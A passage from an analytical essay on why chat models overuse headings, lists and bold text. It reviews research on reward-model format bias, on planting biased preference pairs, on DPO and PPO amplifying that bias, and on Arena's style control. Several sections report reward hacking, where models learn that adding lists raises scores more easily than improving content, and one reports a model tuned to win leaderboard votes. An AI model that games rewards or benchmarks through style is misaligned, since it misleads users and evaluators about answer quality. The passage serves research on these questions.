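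Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test. They had seven chat models answer Arena requests, picked out answers that contained a given pattern, and removed the pattern while leaving everything else alone. This gave 200 pairs for each pattern. If a judge were indifferent to the pattern, the version that had it would win about half the time, give or take seven points for chance. These are the actual win rates, with a tie counting as half a win:

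| Judge | How it judges | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | chat model asked to choose | 89.5% | 75.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | model trained to give verdicts | 99.25% | 88.75% |
| Pairwise model | compares two answers directly | 97% | 93.5% |
| FsfairX | ordinary reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias | FsfairX, retrained to remove other biases | 77.5% | 84% |
| ArmoRM | scores several qualities separately | 98% | 50.5% |
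| Zephyr | reward implied by a DPO model | 37.5% | 50% or 82% |

Six of the seven judges strongly favoured bold text, and at least five favoured lists. They agreed much less about other patterns. Responses with emojis, for example, won 97 percent of the time with Skywork-Critic but 15 percent with FsfairX, so these models do not simply reward all decoration.

A win rate shows which version scores higher but not by how much. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 to the score of every answer with bold text. Bold text would then win all of these comparisons, yet the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that labellers choose it only 50.25 percent of the time. Ordinary reward models almost never give two different answers the same score, so even a trivial preference can produce a very high win rate in this test. GPT-4 Turbo, which could declare a tie, did so in 19 percent of the bold-text pairs.

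Another of the paper's experiments gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 write up to 256 answers to each request and kept the one scored highest by a reward model they had deliberately biased towards both bold text and lists. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 percent, and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 percent. The bias was evidently one of several influences on the score. If layout had dominated, nearly all the selected answers would have had both bold text and lists, unless the candidates for most requests already shared one layout.

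### Comparisons that rate specific qualities

Zhang and colleagues report that UltraFeedback has less pronounced biases than the other collections. Its labeller, GPT-4, scored each answer separately for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average won. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference, because these qualities have less to do with layout. A judge asked which answer is better can count anything, including neat formatting, but has little reason to consider formatting when asked whether a statement is true.

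The figures support this for bold text but not for lists. Preferred answers in UltraFeedback were 1.2 times as likely as rejected ones to contain bold text, compared with 1.7 times in Arena and 2.5 times in AlpacaEval. For lists, the ratio was between 1.2 and 1.25 in all three. ArmoRM, which also scores separate qualities, shows the opposite pattern in the controlled test, with no preference for lists and an extreme preference for bold text. The collections also differ in their requests and in the models that wrote the answers. Specific questions may therefore help, but this evidence can't show that they remove the bias.

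### Planting the bias on purpose

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They started with UltraFeedback comparisons and removed every one containing the pattern they were studying. A reward model trained on the rest had a win rate of 51 percent for lists. They then added pairs in which the chosen answer had a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it. When these pairs made up 0.7 percent of the data, the win rate for lists rose to 77.5 percent.

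The original dataset held 71,600 comparisons, so 0.7 percent is at most about 500 pairs. Even fewer pairs produced most of the effect, since 0.14 percent was enough to reach a win rate of 71.5 percent, and doubling the share from 0.7 to 1.4 percent added only two points. The win rate for bold text, by contrast, started at 57.5 percent even though the training data contained no bold text, reached only 66 percent with 0.35 percent of planted pairs, and rose to 88 percent with 0.7 percent.

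These results make it plausible that a slight imbalance among real labellers could produce a strong bias. But the planted pairs were unusually easy to learn from. The two answers in each pair differed only in the pattern, so nothing else could account for the choice, whereas real pairs differ in many ways at once. The researchers had also removed all the comparisons that might have contradicted the pattern, and every planted pair favoured the list, whatever the request. The experiment shows that reward models quickly learn a general preference for lists when the data contain no contrary examples. Planting pairs that favoured lists for recipes and prose for letters would have been more informative about register, because it would have tested whether the reward model learned the distinction.

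### How training amplifies the bias

Zhang and colleagues next trained chat models with these rewards. For the main comparison, they chose a version of Llama 3 that had only had supervised fine-tuning, because it used little bold text. They used a reward model whose training data included planted pairs for both patterns. In offline DPO, the model writes all its answers before training starts. In iterative DPO, it trains on a third of the requests, writes fresh answers to the next third, and so on. PPO also keeps scoring new answers as the model changes.

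| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The methods that keep generating new answers amplified the bias most. Adding a list is easier than improving the content, so a model that gets repeated chances to raise its score will soon find that lists work. The mathematics points the same way. Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference model with the latest version after each round of iterative DPO, so the penalty for drifting started again from zero. If each round reached the mathematically best solution and the structured answer had a score advantage of $d$, its odds after $k$ rounds would be

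$$\text{odds after } k \text{ rounds} = \text{starting odds} \times e^{kd/\beta}$$

Three rounds would therefore have the same effect as one round with a penalty a third as large.

Over the same three rounds, the iterative model's score on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length rose from 10.2 to 33.1 percent, so developers who followed only that benchmark would have concluded that training was going very well.

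The effect also appears without planted pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured two published models that other teams had trained from the same starting point, using reward models trained on more preference data. One, trained with iterative DPO, used bold text in 41.5 percent of its answers, more than any of the deliberately biased models. The other, trained with PPO, used lists in 57.4 percent of its answers.

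A separate experiment applied offline DPO, with four different reward models, to a version of Llama 3 that already used a lot of bold text and lists. Both patterns became more common with all four reward models, including the one trained on data without the patterns. That reward model had shown no preference for lists when the text was otherwise identical. The most likely reason for the increase in lists is that the Llama model's more complete answers tended to contain them, so rewarding completeness also rewarded lists. If so, part of the increase does not come from a bias towards lists.

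All these rates are averages over a mixed set of requests. A rise in lists from 27 to 56 percent could mean that the model started using them for all kinds of requests, or that it used them for nearly every request that suits a list and for no others. The experiments show that the average changed, but not that $b$ in the earlier equation fell.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how an average preference could remove the contrast between registers. Suppose that 80 percent of requests are practical and 20 percent are personal. On practical requests, lists have a score advantage of +1, so labellers choose the list $\sigma(1) \approx 73$ percent of the time. On personal requests the advantage is −1, and they choose the list 27 percent of the time.

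Now suppose that the reward model ignores the request when it scores layout, and has to use one advantage, $\delta$, for everything. The best fit makes the predicted rate equal to the overall rate in the data:

$$\sigma(\delta) = 0.8\,\sigma(1) + 0.2\,\sigma(-1) \approx 0.64, \qquad \delta = \ln\frac{0.64}{0.36} \approx 0.57$$

Because practical cases outnumber personal ones in the preference data, the reward model predicts that people will choose the list in 64 percent of personal cases, when the true figure is 27 percent.

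Optimisation then makes the error much worse. With a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$ and a chat model that starts out writing lists half the time, the odds of a list become $e^{0.57/0.1} \approx 300$ to 1, so the model uses lists in more than 99 percent of its answers to both kinds of request. Even if it had started with lists in 1 percent of personal notes, it would end with them in about 75 percent.

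Strong optimisation need not make the style uniform, however. If the reward model had learned an advantage of −1 for lists on personal requests, the same calculation would give odds of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, against a list. The chat model would write lists for practical requests and almost never for personal ones, a sharper contrast than humans show. The most important thing is that the reward has the right sign for each kind of request. Near zero, a small error has a large effect: at $\beta = 0.1$, a learned advantage of −0.1 on personal requests leads to lists 27 percent of the time, and one of +0.1 leads to lists 73 percent of the time. A reward model could therefore favour lists less for personal requests than for practical ones and still lead the chat model to use them in most condolence notes.

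The example assumes that labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that each pair contains one list and one plain answer of equal quality, and that training reaches the best possible solution. Real training does not reach it, and none of the models Zhang and colleagues trained from the lightly formatted version of Llama 3 used lists in more than 56 percent of answers. The most important assumption is that the reward model applies the same advantage to every request.

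Comparing averages would not reveal this kind of fault. In the example, the reward model predicts that people will choose lists 64 percent of the time, and they do, so the averages match. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models largely match people's preferences about structure in answers to short general questions. A reward model could do this and still be badly wrong about letters.

### Whether the reward takes account of the request

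The quantity to measure is the advantage of a list for a particular request $x$:

$$d(x) = r(x, \text{list}) - r(x, \text{plain})$$

If the reward doesn't depend on the situation, $d(x)$ is the same for every request. If the reward suits the situation, $d(x)$ is positive for a packing list and negative for a condolence note. A simple experiment would be to write recipes, reports and letters in both layouts, score them, and compare the averages by type of request. Yet measurements of format bias by type of request are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues pooled their requests, and could only use those that some model had already answered using the pattern being tested. This probably excluded many cases in which a list would look odd.

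Reward models do use the request for some purposes. *Poolwise* (2026) compared the scores that answers receive when paired with their original request and with a random one. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent open reward model, it found a margin of 3.16 points in favor of the original request. But an explanation of mortgages is a bad reply to a question about sunsets whatever its layout, so a reward model could pass this test just by matching topics.

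The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) is a closer test. It uses answers in four styles and a separate request to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, a terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request to explain the term at a safety workshop for teenagers. Three Skywork reward models were right between 65 and 70 percent of the time on average, so their scores evidently reflect the requested style to some extent, but they make many mistakes. The task is also often harder in practice, because a language model wrote each of the benchmark's requests to point to one of the styles. People often leave the style unstated, as when a colleague asks for a condolence note without mentioning that it should have no headings.

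Tests on creative writing suggest that reward models are less able to detect what suits a genre. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) collected 1,800 pairs of texts from eight genres in English and Chinese. Both texts in each pair were correct and similar in length. Standard reward models picked the text that people preferred only 52.7 percent of the time. But the benchmark tests judgements of literary quality, on which readers often disagree, and it does not test layout separately.

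Other benchmarks test whether layout can outweigh content. RM-Bench presents correct and incorrect answers on chat, code, mathematics and safety in three forms each: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a reward model that relies on length or Markdown will do well when the correct answer is more elaborate and badly when the incorrect one is. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on pairs in which the incorrect answer was more elaborate. The models chose the correct answer 53 percent of the time on average, barely better than guessing, with a range of 45 to 60 percent. This suggests that style influences rewards where it shouldn't, although some errors may come from questions that are hard in any style. The influence could also differ between kinds of request.

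Liu and colleagues also came closest to testing whether reward models favour plain answers when people do. They selected Arena comparisons in which the user had preferred the shorter answer and that answer was no more heavily formatted than the other. The same five reward models agreed with the users between 20 and 51 percent of the time. These figures are low partly because of how the comparisons were selected. If 69 percent of users would choose the structured answer in every pair, selecting the votes for the plain answer would keep only the minority's choices, and a reward model that always predicted the majority correctly would score zero. Some of the apparent errors therefore reflect ordinary disagreement between people. The results also combine all kinds of request, so they can't show whether the reward models did any better on personal ones.

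The data may contain few useful examples, which is a more basic reason to expect reward models to generalise badly here. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) estimated how often traits are relevant to a comparison. Structured formatting scored 0.71 in general Arena data but only 0.20 in PRISM, a dataset of conversations that often concern values and controversial topics. If labellers seldom see a list next to a plain answer to a personal request, the reward model has to extrapolate from practical requests, where lists do well. In the worked example, reducing the share of personal pairs from 20 to 5 percent would raise the learned advantage of lists from 0.57 to 0.89.

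PRISM also raises a problem for this view, because its raters' preference for lists seems to have depended little on the type of conversation. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings of answers on a scale of 1 to 100. Among answers to the same request, an increase of one standard deviation in lists and headings went with a rating 1.93 points higher. This increase in rating was about half a point smaller in conversations about values and in those about controversial topics, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Even the largest reductions consistent with the data would have left ratings higher for answers with more lists and headings. The effect of length, by contrast, clearly varied with the type of conversation.

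Chen and colleagues also separated how much preferences differed between people from how much they differed between one person's conversations. For length, the two were equally large. For lists and headings, the estimated spread was 0.076 between people and 0.001 between conversations, in units of each rater's usual variation. Some people liked lists more than other people did, but each person liked them about equally from one conversation to the next. A reward model trained on these ratings would have almost no difference between situations to learn, so it would lose little accuracy by ignoring the situation.

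PRISM does not show that people want bullet points in condolence notes. Its participants were talking to a chatbot about their own questions and opinions, half of the answers were under 58 words, and the three conversation types did not separate out requests for a letter or a message to someone else. The −1 in the worked example is plausible, but it can't be tested with PRISM.

### What reward bias can explain about grammar

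Nearly all of this evidence concerns layout and length. A bias toward headings and bold text can't explain why chat models use so many nominalisations and participial clauses, so this view needs separate evidence that reward models favour dense grammar.

The best available evidence concerns jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 short questions from Arena and had a language model write two versions of each answer, one with more technical language. In one example, the plain statement that exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure becomes "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". As in the message about the boiler, the grammar changes as well as the vocabulary, with abstract nouns replacing an everyday verb phrase. Four reward models ranked more than half of these pairs differently from the majority of human judges, and they ranked the technical version higher much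 more often than people did.

Labellers favoured jargon only slightly in the reward models' training data. When just one of two answers contained jargon, they chose that answer 54.4 percent of the time. As with the planted lists, a weak preference in the labels apparently became a strong one in the reward. But the rewriting added both specialist terms and heavier grammar, so the test can't separate their effects. The test also used only factual questions, so it doesn't show whether rewards favour jargon in a message to a friend.

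Kou and colleagues found that preference training made ten families of open models less responsive to informal English. This links preference training to a loss of grammatical range, but it doesn't show that a reward model misjudged what people wanted. Labellers who preferred formal replies to casual questions would have produced the same result.

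## The view that readers prefer structured answers

Labellers may have chosen structured answers simply because they like them. If most people who use chat models enjoy headings and lists, a reward model that scores them higher is accurate, and the style's critics are generalising from their own taste. An editor who finds a bulleted answer about exercise ugly may be wrong about what the person who asked would rather read. This view also easily explains why competing companies' models lay out their answers similarly, since the companies all collect judgements from much the same public.

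The evidence for this view is good for short factual questions, and stronger for layout than for grammar. It is much thinner for letters and personal conversations, where the uniform style is most out of place.

### One answer with and without structure

Testing whether people like structure itself requires pairs of answers that differ in little else. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs from the same 100 Arena questions as in their jargon test. GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to be more structured, with an instruction to change nothing else. Any rewrite may also alter the wording, so comparing it with the original would mix two effects. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the structured version again to undo the change, and compared the two rewrites, which should share any general side effects of rewriting. (The instruction that the paper prints for this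 last step asks for the removal of flattery, not structure. This is probably a copying mistake, because two structured versions would have given people little to choose between.)

Three paid raters in the United States or Britain judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then compared the raters' choices with those of four reward models, using two measures. Let $\Delta_i$ be the reward model's score for the version of answer $i$ that has the feature, minus its score for the other version. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most raters preferred the version with the feature, and 0 otherwise. Then

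$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with the feature, and miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with people. A reward model can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated. Suppose a reward model and a group of raters each prefer the list in eight pairs out of ten, but the two exceptions are different pairs for each. Both have a skew of 80 percent, but they disagree on four pairs, so miscalibration is 40 percent.

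The table also gives the results for extra length and jargon:

| Feature | Reward models preferred the version with it | People preferred the version with it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same |
| Extra length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

This is the best evidence that readers like structure. The raters usually rejected padding and jargon, so they didn't favour everything that makes an answer look elaborate. The reward models' choices also differed from people's less often for structure (about 15 percent of pairs) than for any of the other four features, which included flattery and vagueness. When the researchers retrained the models to reward structure less, their choices differed from people's slightly more often, if anything. On this reading, the judges that favoured lists and bold text in the tests by Zhang and colleagues had largely learned a real human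 preference.

The same table is evidence against extending the view to grammar. The jargon versions had denser grammar as well as harder words, and people chose them only about a fifth of the time. If readers dislike dense prose even in answers to factual questions, their preferences can't explain why chat models write so much of it.

Two details of the procedure probably inflated the result for structure. The instructions told raters to pay close attention to the "content and formatting" of the answers, which ordinary readers may not do. Taking the majority of three votes also exaggerates any preference. If each rater independently chose the structured version with probability 0.8, the majority would choose it with probability

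$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

A majority verdict of about 90 percent is therefore compatible with one person in five preferring the plain version of any given answer.

The low miscalibration mostly reflects a general preference for structure that people and reward models share. Two judges who each picked the structured version at random 89.5 percent of the time would disagree on $2 \times 0.895 \times 0.105 \approx 19$ percent of pairs, and the actual figure is only a little lower. Very little of the agreement comes from the cases where people wanted plain text, which are the ones that matter for register, so the low miscalibration does not show that the reward models could predict them.

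### Why the average correlations look different

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict the one for structure. They correlated the presence of each feature with the choices people and a reward model made on the rewritten pairs. Averaged over all five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. Read alone, these averages suggest that people slightly dislike the features the reward model favors.

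The average can hide differences between features. If the human correlation for structure were +0.4, the other four would only have to average −0.25 to bring the overall figure to −0.12. People could therefore like lists, and the average would still be negative if they disliked padding, jargon and vagueness enough. The averages are good evidence that reward models overvalue the five features taken together, but they don't show how people or reward models treat lists in particular.

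In a sample of 2,500 ordinary preference pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models, labellers chose the answer with a list 65.5 percent of the time when only one answer had one. This preference is clear but much weaker than in the rewritten pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the only difference. In ordinary pairs, one answer may also be wrong or incomplete, which gives labellers better reasons to choose. Ordinary pairs can also overstate the preference for lists, because the answers with lists may have had better content.

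### Style control in Arena's rankings

In 2024, Claude models ranked lower on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) than anecdotal experience suggested they should, and GPT-4o mini ranked surprisingly high. To address this, LMSYS, the research group behind the site, separated layout from content using a method it called style control, which it describes in *Does style matter?* (2024).

The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula to give each model a strength $\beta$ that best fits the votes. Style control adds a term for each difference in style between the two answers:

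$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

For each feature $k$, such as length or the number of headings, $z_k$ is the difference between the answers divided by their total, then put on a common scale. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra tokens count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, and for very little between answers of 500 and 520. It also means that one list counts for as much as twenty when the other answer has none. The coefficient $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly votes follow the feature, and $\beta$ now measures a model's strength with style held equal. These were the fitted coefficients:

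| Style terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit of $z$ is a standard deviation, as is usual, then an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one would win 56 percent of votes. An answer with one standard deviation more lists would win 52.8 percent when the regression leaves out length, but only 50.8 percent when it includes length. Most of the apparent preference for lists is therefore a preference for longer answers, or for whatever tends to make longer answers better.

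The adjustment still moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Layout controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Several models initially shared sixth place with close scores, so a small change could move one of them many places. A model that formats more heavily than its rivals also gains a small advantage in nearly every comparison. The leading model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first under every adjustment.

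These numbers are all consistent with the view that readers really like structure. The regression estimates how votes change with layout, but it doesn't show whether voters are right to care about layout. LMSYS accepts that presentation is part of what people prefer, and separates it from content so that readers of the leaderboard can see both. It also warns that the analysis is observational. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step will be longer and may also be better, and the regression would attribute part of that benefit to length.

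Arena has since made style control part of how it ranks models. The tracking site LLM Reference, in *Chatbot Arena*, lists the style-controlled ranking as the default view of the text leaderboard in October 2026. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, reports that the style coefficients have been fairly stable. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard returned to the ordinary formula, without style control, in August 2025 because style affected votes about search differently from votes in ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena added terms like those for style to control for other biases, including a tendency to prefer the answer on the left.

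When Arena also controlled for emojis and emotional tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. The Llama result shows how a style that readers like can end up in a model. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

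### How much tastes vary

Readers can prefer structure on average even if a large minority dislike it. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated the average preference and how much it varies between voters, using 115,396 English-language Arena votes cast in 2024 and 2025. They had a language model grade the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, which let them compare equally accurate answers. The win rates below are for a voter with average tastes choosing between otherwise identical answers. The rates for lists, headings and bold text were calculated from the paper's coefficients.

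| Difference between the answers | Average taste | Spread of tastes (standard deviation) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer by one standard deviation | 0.39 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Has a table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 54% |
| 27 more pieces of bold text | 0.06 | 0.26 | 51.5% |
| Count of bulleted lists higher by 22 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 50.7% |
| 7 more headings | 0.02 | 0.01 | 50.5% |

With accuracy and length held fixed, the average voter is almost indifferent to additional lists and headings, yet raters chose structured answers about nine times in ten. The difference may arise because the studies measured different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared answers with and without structure. Fradkin and colleagues estimated the value of each further list or heading, and many of the answers in their data already had plenty. If readers like five bullet points and dislike fifty, the average effect of adding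 more could easily be close to zero. Chat models could then be right to use some structure on factual questions but still use too much.

The spread of preferences matters at least as much as the average. The researchers estimate that 42 percent of users would rather have an answer without a table and 46 percent dislike emojis, though only 9 percent prefer shorter answers. The same calculation suggests that about 41 percent would prefer less bold text. Many users therefore agree with critics of heavy formatting, though far from all of them do.

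A single default style will disappoint many of these people. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that picks the best of ten models' answers to each prompt. Users would prefer its choice to the best single model's answer 54 percent of the time if it used only the prompt, and 65 percent of the time if it also took their tastes into account. Those tastes included preferences for particular models as well as for style, so only part of this gain would come from layout.

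### Different people or different requests

Fradkin and colleagues treated every vote as independent, so they couldn't follow one person from one request to the next. They point out that the spread in their estimates may partly reflect people who change their minds between votes. The 42 percent who don't want a table could be a fixed group of people, or everyone could find a table unhelpful on 42 percent of occasions.

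The 65.5 percent figure from the preference data has the same ambiguity. If every request divided readers in the same way, with 65.5 percent wanting structure, a model that always used structure would satisfy as many people as possible, and adapting to the request would gain nothing. But readers might instead agree about each request, wanting structure for 65.5 percent of requests and plain prose for the rest. The same model would then disappoint every reader on more than a third of requests, while a model that could tell the requests apart would disappoint nobody. Both cases produce the same overall figure, but only the first justifies the uniform style.

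Two studies give some support to the first case. In the PRISM conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed, how much people liked lists varied from person to person but hardly at all across one person's conversations. Fradkin and colleagues likewise found that the value of a table depended far more on the user than on the prompt. But their statistical model described each prompt with only three numbers, which might not be enough to distinguish a condolence note from other short writing tasks.

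Other results suggest that the request matters. Raising one of those three numbers by a standard deviation increased the win rate of a longer answer from 60 to 66 percent. Arena found different style effects in search. In its study of tone, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54 percent of comparisons. Arena thinks the negative answers won because some users ask a model to insult them for fun and vote for one that does it well. If so, voters can recognise a fitting register when the request makes it obvious, and an average over all requests will hide this.

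The test of structure by Bharadwaj and colleagues can't settle whether readers prefer structured answers in general, because all its questions were single sentences ending in a question mark. One of the paper's examples asks for the health benefits of regular exercise, and a list is the natural answer to that for any reader. The test shows that people want lists where lists suit the question, but not what they want in a letter or in a conversation about grief. Arena's votes cover a wider range of prompts, but they also lean towards practical work. In LMArena's data from mid-2025, 25.78 percent of prompts involved coding and 11.65 percent involved creative writing, a category much broader than personal letters.

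Votes on letters are also less informative because the voter isn't the recipient. The colleague who asks for the condolence note can compare two drafts, but the note is for Tom, who is bereaved. If the colleague voted for the draft with bold labels, that wouldn't show that Tom would like to receive it.

Readers' preference for structured answers, even if real and universal, could explain only why models moved toward that style. Training would have to amplify a two-to-one preference for models to use the style almost without exception.

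### Choosing an answer and using it

Comparing two answers during a real conversation is closer to ordinary use than comparing answers the voter may never need. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI. The application occasionally shows users two answers to their latest message, one of them from the model they were already talking to. The conversation then continues from the answer they choose, so they have some reason to choose well.

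These users also favoured longer and more heavily formatted answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 percent. OpenAI's o3, which didn't consistently format its answers in Markdown, rose from ninth place to fifth when the researchers controlled for Markdown alone. Most requests were conversational, and only 12.4 percent involved coding. The preference for formatting is evidently not confined to programmers or to strangers trying out models. Some of the losing answers may have been badly laid out rather than deliberately plain, so these results don't show that users prefer lists to good prose.

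The users had a median age of 31, and 88.6 percent had a college degree. About a third lived in Asia and a quarter in North America. Scale AI pooled them all when it estimated the effects of style, so the results don't show whether older or less educated readers want the same layout. The raters whom Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited had all passed a test for people who do paid AI tasks, and may have learned to look for features that make answers easy to compare.

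Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, a result that calls for caution in reading all these regressions. Few people enjoy waiting, and Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, or that its analysis missed another cause. Layout could work the same way if readers vote for an answer because it looks thorough. Such a vote would be sincere, but it would reflect what readers expected of the answer rather than how well it satisfied them.

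Votes on single pairs also can't show whether readers tire of the same layout over time. The benchmark *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) follows conversations over ten sessions and rates, among other things, whether a model matches the user's formality and preferred length. But a language model plays the user and gives the ratings, so the results are not evidence about real readers.

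A comprehension test would measure something different. Researchers could give people the same explanation as a list or as prose, take it away, and ask what it said and why each step followed from the last. People given the list might well remember more of the points, because separate items are easy to find and count, but those given prose might be better able to explain the steps. Prose connects points with words such as "because" and "although", which writers often drop when they turn a paragraph into bullet points. Readers who preferred the list on sight could therefore remember more from it but understand less of the reasoning.

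## The view that the habit starts before preference training

On the third view, the uniform style enters before preference training, which at most strengthens it. Labellers can only choose between answers that a model already writes, so a layout that both answers share can't come from the labellers' taste or from a fault in the reward model. The style could come from the web text used in pretraining, much of which uses Markdown, or from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, many of which other chat models wrote. The evidence for the example answers is much stronger.

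### Markdown in web text

Markdown is a way of marking layout in plain text. A hash sign at the start of a line makes a heading, a hyphen or an asterisk makes a bullet point, and double asterisks around a word make it bold. John Gruber published it in 2004, and Stack Overflow, Reddit and writers of software documentation later adopted it. Freeburg (2026) argues in *The Last Fingerprint* that developers unintentionally train models on a lot of Markdown because they select well-organised pages, many of which come from sites that use it.

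Freeburg has no figure for the amount. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, counted layout in 100,000 documents from each of two public collections of training text. These are the rates per 1,000 tokens:

| Feature | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 1.12 | 0.09 |
| Numbered lists | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Headings | 0.34 | 0.0004 |

The Pile has about 800 times as many headings as Dolma. Some of these are probably code comments, which can also begin with a hash sign. Any general claim about how much Markdown is in models' training data therefore depends heavily on the collection.

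These averages are also weak evidence about register. A base model learns how likely a heading is given the text before it, and headings are common in software manuals and rare in letters. A model that learned this perfectly would vary its layout as much as people do, with a slope $b$ of 1. Mahapatra points out that people mostly ask chat models for explanations, which have more structure than the average web page, so a model can use more headings than its training text without having learned anything wrong. Models can write headings because their training text contains Markdown, but that doesn't explain why they would put them in condolence notes.

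Web text could still cause the fault, because the pages that most resemble a chat are on question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, where answers use Markdown. A base model might learn that replies to strangers' questions have lists, and later treat a request for a letter as one more question. This is a guess, but it would explain why the layout of a reply spreads to the letter inside it.

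### Registers in the training text

The mix of registers could also influence a model's grammar. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to sort English web pages by register. The classifier labelled about 695 billion tokens as informational description, such as wikis, and 314 billion as forum discussion, but only 32 billion as interviews and speeches. The researchers then trained small models (1.71 billion parameters) on single registers and on mixtures, and tested them with multiple-choice questions on knowledge and reasoning.

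A model trained on the whole collection beat every model trained on only one of the nine main registers. The best mixtures combined instructions, descriptions and opinion, with or without narrative. Scores fell when the researchers gave part of the same training budget to forum discussion, and then to speech as well. News did surprisingly badly, while opinion did surprisingly well.

Myntti and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who chooses training text by test scores has a reason to cut the registers closest to conversation, where chat models differ most from people, though the study did not examine how the models write. Such filtering is unlikely to be the main cause, since large base models continue human texts in a human style. Nieth and colleagues argue that continuing a text mainly tests what a model learned in pretraining, so success at it suggests that the models still learned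 the registers at that stage.

### Essays with and without Markdown

Freeburg asked twelve chat models from five companies to write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, ten for nearly every model. Each model wrote one set with no instruction about layout, and another with an instruction to write flowing paragraphs without Markdown. Freeburg then counted headings, lists and bold text, and also em dashes, the long dashes that many readers take as a sign of AI writing. These are the rates per 1,000 words for six of the models:

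| Model | Layout, no instruction | Layout, Markdown banned | Em dashes, no instruction | Em dashes, Markdown banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 0 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.15 | 0 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 0 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 0 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.43 | 0.29 |

With the instruction, only Claude Haiku 3.5 still used any layout, but em dashes often remained. In a further test on four models, Freeburg banned em dashes by name, and GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 per 1,000 words.

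Freeburg argues that Markdown uses hyphens and dashes to mark boundaries between parts of a document, and that the em dash is what remains of this habit once the obvious layout is gone. Among the twelve models, those that used more layout tended to use more em dashes, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, but later training that encouraged both would produce the same correlation. The em dash also has no function in Markdown, so a model that is told not to use Markdown and keeps using em dashes is not disobeying. The eight published human essays in Freeburg's sample ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words, so most of the models' rates are not unusual in themselves.

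The two Llama models used no em dashes, although Freeburg assumes that Meta trained them on similar web text. Later training must therefore have a large influence, as Freeburg accepts. This makes the theory hard to test, because one can explain frequent em dashes as a Markdown habit that later training amplified, and their absence as a habit that it suppressed. The experiment is better evidence that layout and prose style can change independently, because an instruction can remove every heading from an essay and leave its punctuation almost unchanged.

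### A base model with more layout than its tuned version

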